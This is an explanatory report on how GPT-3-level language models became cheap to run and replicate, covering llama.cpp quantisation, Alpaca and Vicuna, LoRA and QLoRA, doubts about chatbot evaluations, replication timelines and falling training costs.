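Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, wrote llama.cpp. His original description, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, says that he "hacked [it] in an evening" and had no idea whether it worked correctly. It did work, and Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes using it to run the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on his laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years before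 he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own machine.

Other people ran the 7B model on smaller machines. One got it working on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at 10 seconds per token. Another ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and the next day someone reached one second per token on an older Pixel 5, according to Willison in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. A 100-word answer would have taken about 22 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and a little over two minutes on the Pixel 5. That was too slow for most people to use regularly, but it meant that ordinary hardware had enough memory and only needed faster software.

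### Why the model fitted on a laptop

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes (16 bits) per parameter. Gerganov used quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 3.5 gigabytes. The actual files were slightly larger, at 4 gigabytes for the 7B model and just under 8 for the 13B.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a quantisation program divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scaling number for each block. Suppose the largest parameter in a block is 0.35 and the program can store whole numbers from −7 to 7. The scaling number is then 0.35 ÷ 7, or 0.05, and the program divides every parameter in the block by it and rounds the result. A parameter of 0.12 becomes 2.4, which the program stores as 2 and later reads back as 0.10. The scaling numbers take up space too, which probably explains most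 of the extra file size. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) explains why the blocks need to be small. One unusually large parameter increases the scaling number for its whole block, so the others all round to a few values near zero.

BLOOM, by comparison, was the size of GPT-3. Ben Cottier calculated that its weights filled 329 gigabytes, and he thought the most efficient way to run it was to rent a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s for about $10 an hour. That is the $240 a day in his earlier estimate, or roughly $90,000 a year. He guessed that 5,000 people in the world had the skills to do this, with a 90% interval of 100 to 45,000. To get that number, he started from the number of computer science graduates in the United States and assumed that one in 10,000 would qualify. One reader, who had run a 120-billion-parameter model with Hugging Face's software in about five hours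 for $10, thought the guess was far too low.

LLaMA-13B roughly matches GPT-3 on benchmarks, and its 4-bit file is about 41 times smaller than BLOOM's 16-bit one. Quantisation accounts for a factor of about 3, and the smaller number of parameters for a factor of 13.5. Meta's decision to train a small model on a lot of text therefore did more than quantisation to make GPT-3-class text possible on a laptop.

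Cottier had also compared the cost of using a model with the cost of developing it. He first estimated that even the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model, such as a coding assistant for a million programmers, would need only about a fifth as much spending on compute as development. In February 2023 he corrected this, saying he now thought that using the most commercially successful models took much more compute in total than developing them. At Facebook, about 70% of the power capacity for AI went to running models, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. At Google, running models took about three fifths of the energy used for machine learning. Both figures cover every kind of machine learning, including systems that recommend posts, so they are weak evidence about language models in particular.

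He still advised that policy should focus on who develops models. A developer has to pay for most of a training run before getting anything useful, while a user can start with one machine and add more later. The laptop runs support him, since one person with the weights could start for the price of the electricity, although a company with millions of customers may spend more on answering them than it spent on training.

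### How Stanford and LMSYS made their chatbots

LLaMA was a base model and often failed to follow instructions. Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on answers from OpenAI's models, followed instructions more reliably.

| | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
| Examples | 52,000 requests with answers | about 70,000 conversations |
| Who wrote the answers | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
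| Cost of the data | under $500 | none reported |
| Training | 3 hours on 8 A100s, under $100 | a day on 8 A100s, about $300 |
| Judge of quality | its five student authors | GPT-4 |
| Result | 90 wins to 89 against text-davinci-003 | 92% of ChatGPT's score |

To build Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 requests and answers written by people. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, and used it to generate 52,000 examples in the same style. This cost less than $500, whereas people would have needed months to write that many. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on the results. OpenAI's terms of use forbid developing competing models with its output, which was one of Stanford's stated reasons for limiting Alpaca to academic use. Stanford published the recipe and the data, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights.

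The Vicuna team collected conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, so it did not need to buy answers. It trained the model on ChatGPT's side of each conversation. Because the conversations were complete, they gave Vicuna more training than Alpaca on follow-up questions and long replies. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the training cost at around $1,000 at normal prices. The team cut this to $300 by renting spare machines that the cloud provider could take back at any time, and using software that moved the job elsewhere when that happened.

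These prices cover only the last step. Alpaca's training took 24 GPU-hours, while Meta had used about 3,400 times as many (82,432) to train the base model, LLaMA-7B. For Vicuna the ratio was about 700. At Google's full rental price of $2.93 an hour, training LLaMA-7B would have cost about $240,000, not counting Meta's experiments. Anyone could make a chatbot for $600 in March 2023 only because Meta had already trained the base model and OpenAI had already paid for the models that wrote the training answers.

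### Doubts about the scores

The Stanford students compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote each answer. With 179 decided comparisons, the score of 90 to 89 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. A larger problem is that the test consisted of everyday requests such as writing emails. LMSYS later said the best chatbots answered these questions so well that people had trouble telling them apart. Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

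For Vicuna, GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, helped write 80 questions and then marked the answers out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, hence the 92% (LMSYS's headline says "90%*", and the asterisk leads to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific"). Two other numbers on the same page make the percentage look less impressive:

- LLaMA-13B, with no fine-tuning at all, scored 513 against Vicuna's 694. That is 74% of Vicuna's score, or about two thirds of ChatGPT's, for a model that often failed to do what it was asked.
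- Vicuna's own total was 638 when GPT-4 read its answers beside ChatGPT's and 704 when it read them beside Alpaca's. GPT-4 was marking each answer relative to its neighbour.

Vicuna's score of 92% doesn't mean it has 92% of ChatGPT's ability. In the direct comparison, which is easier to interpret, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

### LoRA

Alpaca and Vicuna were both made by full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter and needs several times as much memory as running the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that increase. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA* (2021), two years before LLaMA, and could test it on GPT-3 itself because Microsoft had licensed it.

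A layer of a language model consists mainly of large tables of numbers, called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, exactly as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

new matrix = W + B × A

B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, but A and B together contain only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. The 8 is called the rank, and the user can choose a different value.

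A rank-8 correction can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions out of 4,096. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model needs only a few directions, because the model already has most of the necessary abilities and only has to use them differently. Their results agreed, and on GPT-3 even a rank of one or two could be enough. Training starts with B set to zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. After training, the user can add the correction to W permanently, so the model runs at its original speed.

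LoRA cut the memory for fine-tuning GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saving in storage was much larger. With rank 4, and corrections for two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, the new numbers come to

96 × 2 × (2 × 4 × 12,288) ≈ 18.9 million.

At two bytes each, the parameters LoRA trains for GPT-3 take up less than 40 megabytes, in line with the 35 megabytes that Hu and colleagues report. A complete copy of the model takes up 350 gigabytes. A hundred specialised versions of GPT-3 would need 354 gigabytes if they shared one copy of the model, instead of 35 terabytes.

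An adapter is a file that changes a model's behaviour and contains none of the original weights. It is small enough to send by email, and somebody who already had LLaMA could download one in seconds. By November 2023, people had made hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models, according to *S-LoRA* (2023).

### QLoRA and the claim of near parity

LoRA still requires the whole base model to be in memory during training. Full fine-tuning of LLaMA-65B takes more than 780 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per parameter, and the 16-bit weights alone take 130 gigabytes. QLoRA, developed by Dettmers and colleagues, combined LoRA with quantisation and reduced the total to under 48 gigabytes, which fits on a single professional GPU. It keeps the frozen weights in 4 bits, expands each part to 16 bits just before using it, and trains only the adapters.

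They needed some further tricks to make this work well:

- Trained weights usually follow a bell curve, with many values near zero and few far away. The team spaced the 16 available values to match, closer together near zero. On a test of predicting text, models in this format did clearly better than models in ordinary 4-bit whole numbers.
- The program also quantises the scaling numbers. This saves about 0.37 bits per parameter, which sounds trivial but comes to 3 gigabytes for the largest model.
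- When a long text briefly needs too much memory, the program moves some data to the computer's main memory and back.
- The team put adapters on all the large matrices in each layer. The usual practice of adapting only two attention matrices did not match full fine-tuning.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits does not seem to have reduced accuracy after fine-tuning. Across four sizes of LLaMA and two training sets, the average MMLU score was 53.1% with QLoRA and 53.0% with 16-bit LoRA. QLoRA has remained in use, and the 2025 survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* calls it a standard technique.

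The same survey repeats the paper's most famous number, 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, which deserves more suspicion. Dettmers and colleagues trained a family of chatbots called Guanaco on about 9,000 examples from conversations written by volunteers. The largest, with 65 billion parameters, took 24 hours to train on one GPU and reached that score on the 80 Vicuna questions, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The interval around the figure is 4.4 points either way. The result also depended on the order of the answers. Guanaco got 101.9% when its answer came first and 96.7% when ChatGPT's did.

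Human raters and GPT-4 also often disagreed, with an agreement score on individual questions of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human raters ranked the smallest Guanaco model, with 7 billion parameters, third of eight chatbots and ChatGPT seventh. GPT-4 ranked that Guanaco model last. A 7B model that scored 37% on MMLU is unlikely to have been better than ChatGPT, so the human ranking is no more reliable than GPT-4's.

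Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged in their summary that current chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy. They also found that a model could be good at exams and bad at chat. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on a large collection of academic tasks, it got the best MMLU score of any training set they tried, 63.9%, but only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna questions. Guanaco-65B did well at chat, but its MMLU score, 62.2%, was slightly below the 63.4% of the LLaMA model it was built on.

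### Style and knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested what models gain from copying ChatGPT. The eight authors included all seven people who had made Koala. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smallest LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from ShareGPT. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which.

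The raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, and ratings by GPT-4 followed the same trends. But the ratings soon stopped improving as training data was added, and the models did no better on benchmarks than the LLaMA models they were fine-tuned from, and sometimes did worse. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which GPT-3 had also been weak.

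| | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on general ChatGPT conversations | Fine-tuned on 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA-13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 31% | | |

Training on general conversations made the models worse, while training on a narrow set of ChatGPT's answers to the kind of questions being tested closed about two thirds of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT. A company could therefore copy one skill cheaply. Gudibande and colleagues argue that copying everything ChatGPT could do would take a collection of answers closer in size to the original training text.

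The drop from 17% to 10% may exaggerate the harm. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly, and a model trained to chat may give the right name inside a long sentence. For the same reason, some of the gain from the narrow data may come from learning to answer in a few words. Answer format can't explain all the results, because the models also failed to improve on multiple-choice exams and programming.

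The models did learn ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. Two separate ChatGPT answers agreed on this 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked about two machine learning methods, and the imitation model gave an overview, a tidy list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but almost everything in its answer was wrong. Non-expert raters working quickly would have had little chance of noticing. The team had also removed programming prompts from the human test because such raters couldn't check them, and this probably left out some of ChatGPT's clearest advantages.

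Larger base models, by contrast, raised the scores steadily. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that anyone who wanted better open models should work on pre-training. They tested only models of up to 13 billion parameters and used only simple fine-tuning, without learning from human judgements, so their result doesn't rule out that better imitation methods could work.

LMSYS had meanwhile built a larger test of public opinion, Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) combines 42,000 votes with MMLU scores and GPT-4's grades for answers to 80 two-part questions. GPT-3.5-turbo, listed in the table, is the model behind ChatGPT.

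| Model | Arena rating | GPT-4's mark out of 10 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 826 | 2.61 | 47.0% |
| Dolly V2 12B | 850 | 3.28 | 25.7% |
| Alpaca-13B | 930 | 4.53 | 48.1% |
| GPT4All-13B | 986 | 5.41 | 43.0% |
| Koala-13B | 992 | 5.35 | 44.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1061 | 6.39 | 52.1% |
| Guanaco-33B | 1065 | 6.53 | 57.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1130 | 7.94 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1227 | 8.99 | 86.4% |

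The ratings work as in chess, and a difference between two models predicts how often each would win:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(rating deficit / 400))

Untuned LLaMA-13B is rated 304 points below GPT-3.5-turbo and should beat it about 15% of the time, while Vicuna-13B is 69 points below and should win about 40%. Vicuna's fine-tuning closed about three quarters of the gap in ratings but only a fifth of the gap on MMLU. Koala and GPT4All were rated higher than LLaMA but had lower exam scores. These results fit the Berkeley results well, except that Vicuna gained five points on MMLU, which shows that fine-tuning on conversations can change exam scores.

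The models' scores differed more on follow-up questions. Vicuna-13B's average score from GPT-4 fell from 6.81 on the first question of each pair to 5.96 on the second, and Koala's fell from 6.08 to 4.63. GPT-3.5-turbo's fell by only about a quarter of a point.

Dolly's licence allowed commercial use, which no model built on the first LLaMA could offer. But Dolly's exam score was no better than guessing. In June 2023, LMSYS still saw a considerable gap between chatbots based on LLaMA and those with permissive licences.

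### How few examples were enough

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of answering, a small number of good examples should be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team led from Meta, tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-65B on exactly 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote most of the others themselves, and kept the style of the answers uniform. The set has about 750,000 tokens, roughly half a millionth of what LLaMA-65B had already been trained on.

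Raters compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also beat a version of LLaMA-65B trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people.

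The experiment shows convincingly that 1,000 examples can produce a pleasant chatbot. It is weaker evidence about the chatbot's ability, because it relied on the same kind of preference judgements that had misled people about imitation models. The 43% figure also means that raters preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57% of comparisons.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a copy of a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with copies fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific models were far more accurate at their tasks, but GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, preferred the LIMA-style model's mathematics answers, many of which were wrong. This suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning can improve more than style if it targets a specific skill, and that even a strong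 AI judge in 2024 could favour presentation over accuracy.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews several such studies and reaches a similar conclusion. Much of the difference between a base model and its chatbot version is in a small number of stylistic tokens, but the ability to reason through a problem may be less superficial than earlier results suggested. The original finding holds up well for the chatbots of 2023, which were trained on general conversation, but it does not establish a limit on what fine-tuning can do.

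### "We have no moat"

In May 2023, while these experiments were under way, a memo by a Google employee leaked under the title "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The employee pointed to the LLaMA derivatives and cheap methods such as LoRA, and argued that open-source developers were improving faster than the big companies and would soon catch up. Gudibande and colleagues cite the memo as a sign of a growing belief that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage, and designed their study to examine that belief.

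The memo was right that hobbyists and students had done in weeks, for hundreds of dollars, things that had recently needed a company. It was also right that skill in fine-tuning offers little protection against competitors. Gudibande and colleagues agree that two groups with equally good base models can easily copy each other's style and behaviour. They add that a company is vulnerable if all it has is a publicly available model and a private set of examples.

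The evidence is against the memo's main point, which depended on chatbots such as Vicuna being nearly as good as ChatGPT. They were much closer to it in style than in knowledge. Even Guanaco-65B, the largest of them, scored about eight points below GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU and 24 below GPT-4. A year later, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), who strongly favoured open release, still found in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* that open models did worse than closed ones.

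The memo also credited open-source developers with work that Meta had done. None of the LLaMA derivatives improved much on LLaMA's knowledge, and LLaMA came from one of the richest companies in the industry. Strong base models were a moat, and outsiders had crossed it because Meta's weights leaked. Their further progress depended mostly on whether a company with as much compute as Meta would release another model.

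Much of the argument was about ChatGPT and GPT-4, which by then were well ahead of the 2020 GPT-3. But Vicuna-13B had surpassed the original GPT-3. It scored higher on MMLU, could run on a laptop, and followed instructions, which the 2020 model had not been trained to do.

### Misuse

Willison listed spam, automated romance scams, hate speech and disinformation among the likely harms of models that people could run at home. Until then, he wrote, companies such as OpenAI had provided "a thin layer of defence" by controlling access. Stanford's team had added a content filter and a hidden watermark to its online demonstration of Alpaca, but acknowledged that users could get around both once they had the weights or trained their own copy. It closed the demonstration because of hosting costs and the filter's failings. Eiras and colleagues, who support open models, also count this loss of control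 as a disadvantage.

Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers made LLaMA somewhat safer, because the model learned ChatGPT's refusals along with its style. Gudibande and colleagues found that the model's text became less toxic as they added imitation data. Zhou and colleagues included only 13 refusals in their fine-tuning data, and their model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. But users chose the fine-tuning examples, so they could also leave refusals out.

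Two systems are often cited as cases of harmful fine-tuning, and both were reportedly built on EleutherAI's GPT-J rather than LLaMA. One of them, GPT-4chan (2022), was trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, and its maker let it post there. Its origin is well established because he publicly described how he built it and released the weights. He made it as a provocation, so it shows that one person could make an abusive model from open weights, but not that criminals were doing so.

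WormGPT is closer to what people feared. In 2023 somebody advertised it on hacking forums as an unrestricted chatbot that could write fraudulent emails. The seller said it was built on GPT-J, but had every reason to exaggerate or mislead, and outsiders had no published weights to check. The security companies that publicised it also benefit when customers are worried. The episode is decent evidence that criminals were interested in paying for such a tool, but weak evidence of how well it worked or how much fraud it caused. If it was built on GPT-J, its maker could have started in June 2021, when GPT-J was released, almost two years before LLaMA leaked.

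## Whether GPT-3's replication time was typical

GPT-3 took longer to replicate than the other well-known models of its time. Anyone could download a comparable model after about 33 months, compared with six months for GPT-2, four and a half for the image generator DALL-E 2, and 16 for GPT-4.

The table shows the same four events for five models, in months from each model's announcement. The GPT-3 dates are those based on benchmark scores.

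| Event | GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-3 (May 2020) | DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | LLaMA (February 2023) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer has an equal model | 3 | 7 | under 2 | before the announcement | 9 to 12 |
| Approved researchers can get the weights | 6 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Anyone can download the weights | 6 | 33 | 4.5 | a week (leak) | 16 |
| Businesses can use the weights | 9 at most | 38 | 4.5 | 2 for the 7B size, 5 for the largest | 16 |

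These are famous models that somebody chose to copy, so the average for all AI systems may be quite different.

### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and used about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. OpenAI released only the smallest version at first, then larger ones in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. It called this a staged release and wanted the extra time to study possible misuse.

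Other groups built their own versions without waiting for OpenAI. In May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, described Grover, a model with the same design and size as GPT-2 but trained on news articles, for about $25,000. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released OpenGPT-2, trained on their own imitation of OpenAI's WebText. Wired reported that they used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. Connor Leahy had finished his attempt by June, but it was much weaker than the original.

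Toby Shevlane, who compared the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3 in his 2022 doctoral thesis, has argued for structured access, such as OpenAI's API, as an alternative to releasing a model. A staged release only delays when the developer releases the weights.

OpenAI's smaller GPT-2 models also helped people replicate the largest one. Someone could train a small copy, compare it with OpenAI's and fix any mistakes before paying for the large run. People replicating GPT-3 had no small GPT-3 to compare against. An API may also reduce the demand for a copy, since many people only want to use the model.

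It is hard to say how much of GPT-3's longer replication time was due to the API, because the cost of replication rose a hundredfold at the same time. Two graduates with free credits could not have trained GPT-3 even if OpenAI had published smaller versions of it.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. Seven weeks later, Google described its own system, Imagen, and reported that raters preferred its pictures to DALL-E 2's. Neither company released its model's weights. The start-up Stability AI funded Stable Diffusion and developed it with academic researchers and the company Runway. The model was released to approved researchers on 10 August and to everyone on 22 August. Its licence, like BLOOM's, allowed commercial use but forbade certain harmful uses.

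Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the training at 150,000 A100 GPU-hours and $600,000. If the chips ran at about 30% of their maximum speed, that comes to

150,000 × 3,600 × 312 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP,

about a sixth of GPT-3's total. The cost was about a twentieth of the $12 million that Cottier estimated for GPT-3's final run.

Stable Diffusion was cheap partly because of its design. Image generators of this type start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which has 64 × 64 × 4 numbers instead of the 512 × 512 × 3 in the finished image, so each step handles 48 times fewer numbers. A separate network then expands the result to full size.

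The four and a half months between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion understate how long replication took. Stable Diffusion's researchers had published its compression method in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and the training pictures came from LAION, a public collection already under way. Stable Diffusion was a parallel project with a different architecture that finished soon after DALL-E 2. It was also not clearly as good. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) found DALL-E 2 better at producing what the request described, though it did not lead on every measure.

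### The open copies of LLaMA

Since LLaMA's weights had already leaked, developers replicated it mainly to avoid Meta's ban on commercial use. In April 2023 the company Together and several academic partners released RedPajama, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens assembled by following the recipe in Meta's paper. Several open models appeared over the next two months.

| Model | Developer | Weights available | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
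|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | MosaicML, a start-up | 5 May | 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² | 440 A100s for 9.5 days |
| Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 25 May | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 384 A100s for about two months |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | Together and partners | early June | 1 trillion | 4.1 × 10²² | 3,072 V100s on a US government supercomputer |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | two Berkeley researchers | early June | 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² | Google TPUs |

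MosaicML put the cost of MPT-7B at about $200,000. Training took 100,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 82,432 Meta used for LLaMA-7B, so the copy was no cheaper to train than the original. MosaicML saved mainly on experiments, because Meta had already shown that a small model trained on a trillion tokens was worth having.

OpenLLaMA comes closest to a strict replication. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu trained it on the RedPajama data with LLaMA's architecture and training settings, and its average score on their own set of tests was about the same as LLaMA's. It probably meets Cottier's definition, which no copy of GPT-3 does. But it was weak at programming because its tokenizer merged repeated spaces, which carry meaning in code.

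Falcon-40B was not really a copy of LLaMA, since its developers began training it in December 2022, two months before Meta announced LLaMA. They first asked businesses that earned large revenues from the model to pay royalties, but dropped this condition within a week. Businesses that wanted a model like LLaMA-65B could use Falcon-40B, although tests gave conflicting results about which was better, or wait until July 2023 for Llama 2.

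### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and kept its size and training method secret. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 67 times GPT-3's. Google announced Gemini Ultra, a model with comparable scores, in December 2023, and Anthropic released another, Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024.

According to TIME, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4's launch. The date depends on which version of GPT-4 is used for comparison. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126 and the June version 122, while Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, scores 123. By this measure, an open-weight model matched the weaker version about 13 months after GPT-4's launch, though the margins of error on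 all three scores overlap.

Llama 3.1 405B was not a cheap copy. It took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-4. Meta lists 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, the successor to the A100, which would cost about $77 million at $2.50 an hour. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher (133) with far less compute. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the usual formula gives

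6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

less than a sixth of GPT-4's total. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final run at $5.6 million. Most of the difference in cost between the two open models must come from their design, since so little time separated them.

GPT-4 needed far more compute than GPT-3, yet an open model matched it in half the time. This is further evidence that a shortage of compute can't fully explain why matching GPT-3 took 33 months. By 2024 Meta had both a cluster of 16,000 H100s and a policy of releasing its best models.

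All these periods would be longer if they started when training ended. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts the end of GPT-4's training 218 days before its release. On that basis, OpenAI was almost two years ahead of the first open-weight match. For GPT-3, the period from October 2019, Cottier's guess for the end of training, to the LLaMA leak is about 41 months.

### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

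The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls because each dollar buys more computation and developers need less of it to get the same result.

In *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos estimated that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for chips designed for machine learning. At that rate, it would have increased by a factor of about 8.5 in the six and a half years since GPT-3's publication. This is close to the improvement in actual chips. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second, 7.9 times the V100's 125 trillion, and now rents for roughly what the V100 did.

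Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because it includes better architectures, better training settings and better data. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula like DeepMind's, but let the value of each parameter and token grow over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. They also found that greater use of compute had improved the models more than better algorithms had.

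*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) revised the earlier estimate, which implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to under a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so if this is right, progress has been much slower for small models than for large ones.

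Other evidence points to faster progress. In December 2025, Aaron Scher argued in an online post that the compute needed to match an existing model might be falling as much as 60-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' rate of a little under threefold. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 show why the estimates vary so much. Each row below pairs a model with a later one that scored about the same or higher.

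| Earlier model | Later model | Months between | Change in compute | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 1.8 times more | none |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 6 times less | 8 months |
| Claude 2 | Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 9 times less | under 4 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 3 | 8 times less | 1 month |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 7 | 86 times less | 1 month |

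The fastest rates are not believable as general trends. The compute figures for closed models are often guesses, and Epoch AI labels those for Claude 2 and Grok 4 speculative. A developer racing for the best score has little reason to save compute, so later models look efficient by comparison. Developers can also train on text written by stronger models, as Alpaca's did, so some of the compute behind their models was used by whoever trained the stronger ones. Eight months is still a reasonable middle estimate, but Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023.

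### What a GPT-3-level model would cost now

Suppose that a team rents H100s at $2.50 an hour and runs them at 40% of their maximum speed. Each GPU then does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Repeating OpenAI's original run, with all its inefficiencies, would take

3.14 × 10²³ / 1.42 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 221,000 GPU-hours,

or about $550,000. December 2026 is 78 months after GPT-3's publication, so with compute needs halving every eight months, better methods would divide the bill by

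2^(78/8) ≈ 860,

which leaves about $640. The slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, 14 months, gives about $11,600. The fast end, 5 months, gives $11, a good reminder not to extend a trend like this too far.

Actual training runs suggest a cost in the thousands of dollars. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues tested ways of filtering web pages by training models of fixed sizes on the results. With their best data, a 6.9-billion-parameter model scored about 51% on MMLU after 276 billion tokens and about 38% after half as many. GPT-3's score of 43.9% lies between the two. The longer run took 7,300 H100 hours, or $18,000 at the same hourly price, and the shorter one took 3,700 hours, or $9,000. The eight-month trend predicts about $8,000 for June 2024, when the paper appeared, which is slightly too low.

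A cheaper run came in October 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published nanochat, a small set of programs for training a chatbot. He reported that a day's training on eight H100s, about a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, brought a model's MMLU score into the 40s. At his price of $24 an hour for the machine, the run cost about $580, close to the estimate from the trend. But nanochat's later training includes many multiple-choice questions of the kind MMLU uses, so the model has the same advantage over GPT-3 that Flan-T5 had. A model this small would probably do worse than GPT-3 at trivia and most other tasks that depend on stored facts.

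A few thousand dollars seems a fair guess for the cost of training a base model that matches GPT-3 on a range of tests. One completed run that matched it on at least MMLU cost $18,000. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments, and both depend on free, already filtered web text that GPT-3's first imitators did not have.

### Why falling costs need not close the gap

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that cheaper training has two effects. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including those already ahead, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Large investors can therefore reach new capabilities first and keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

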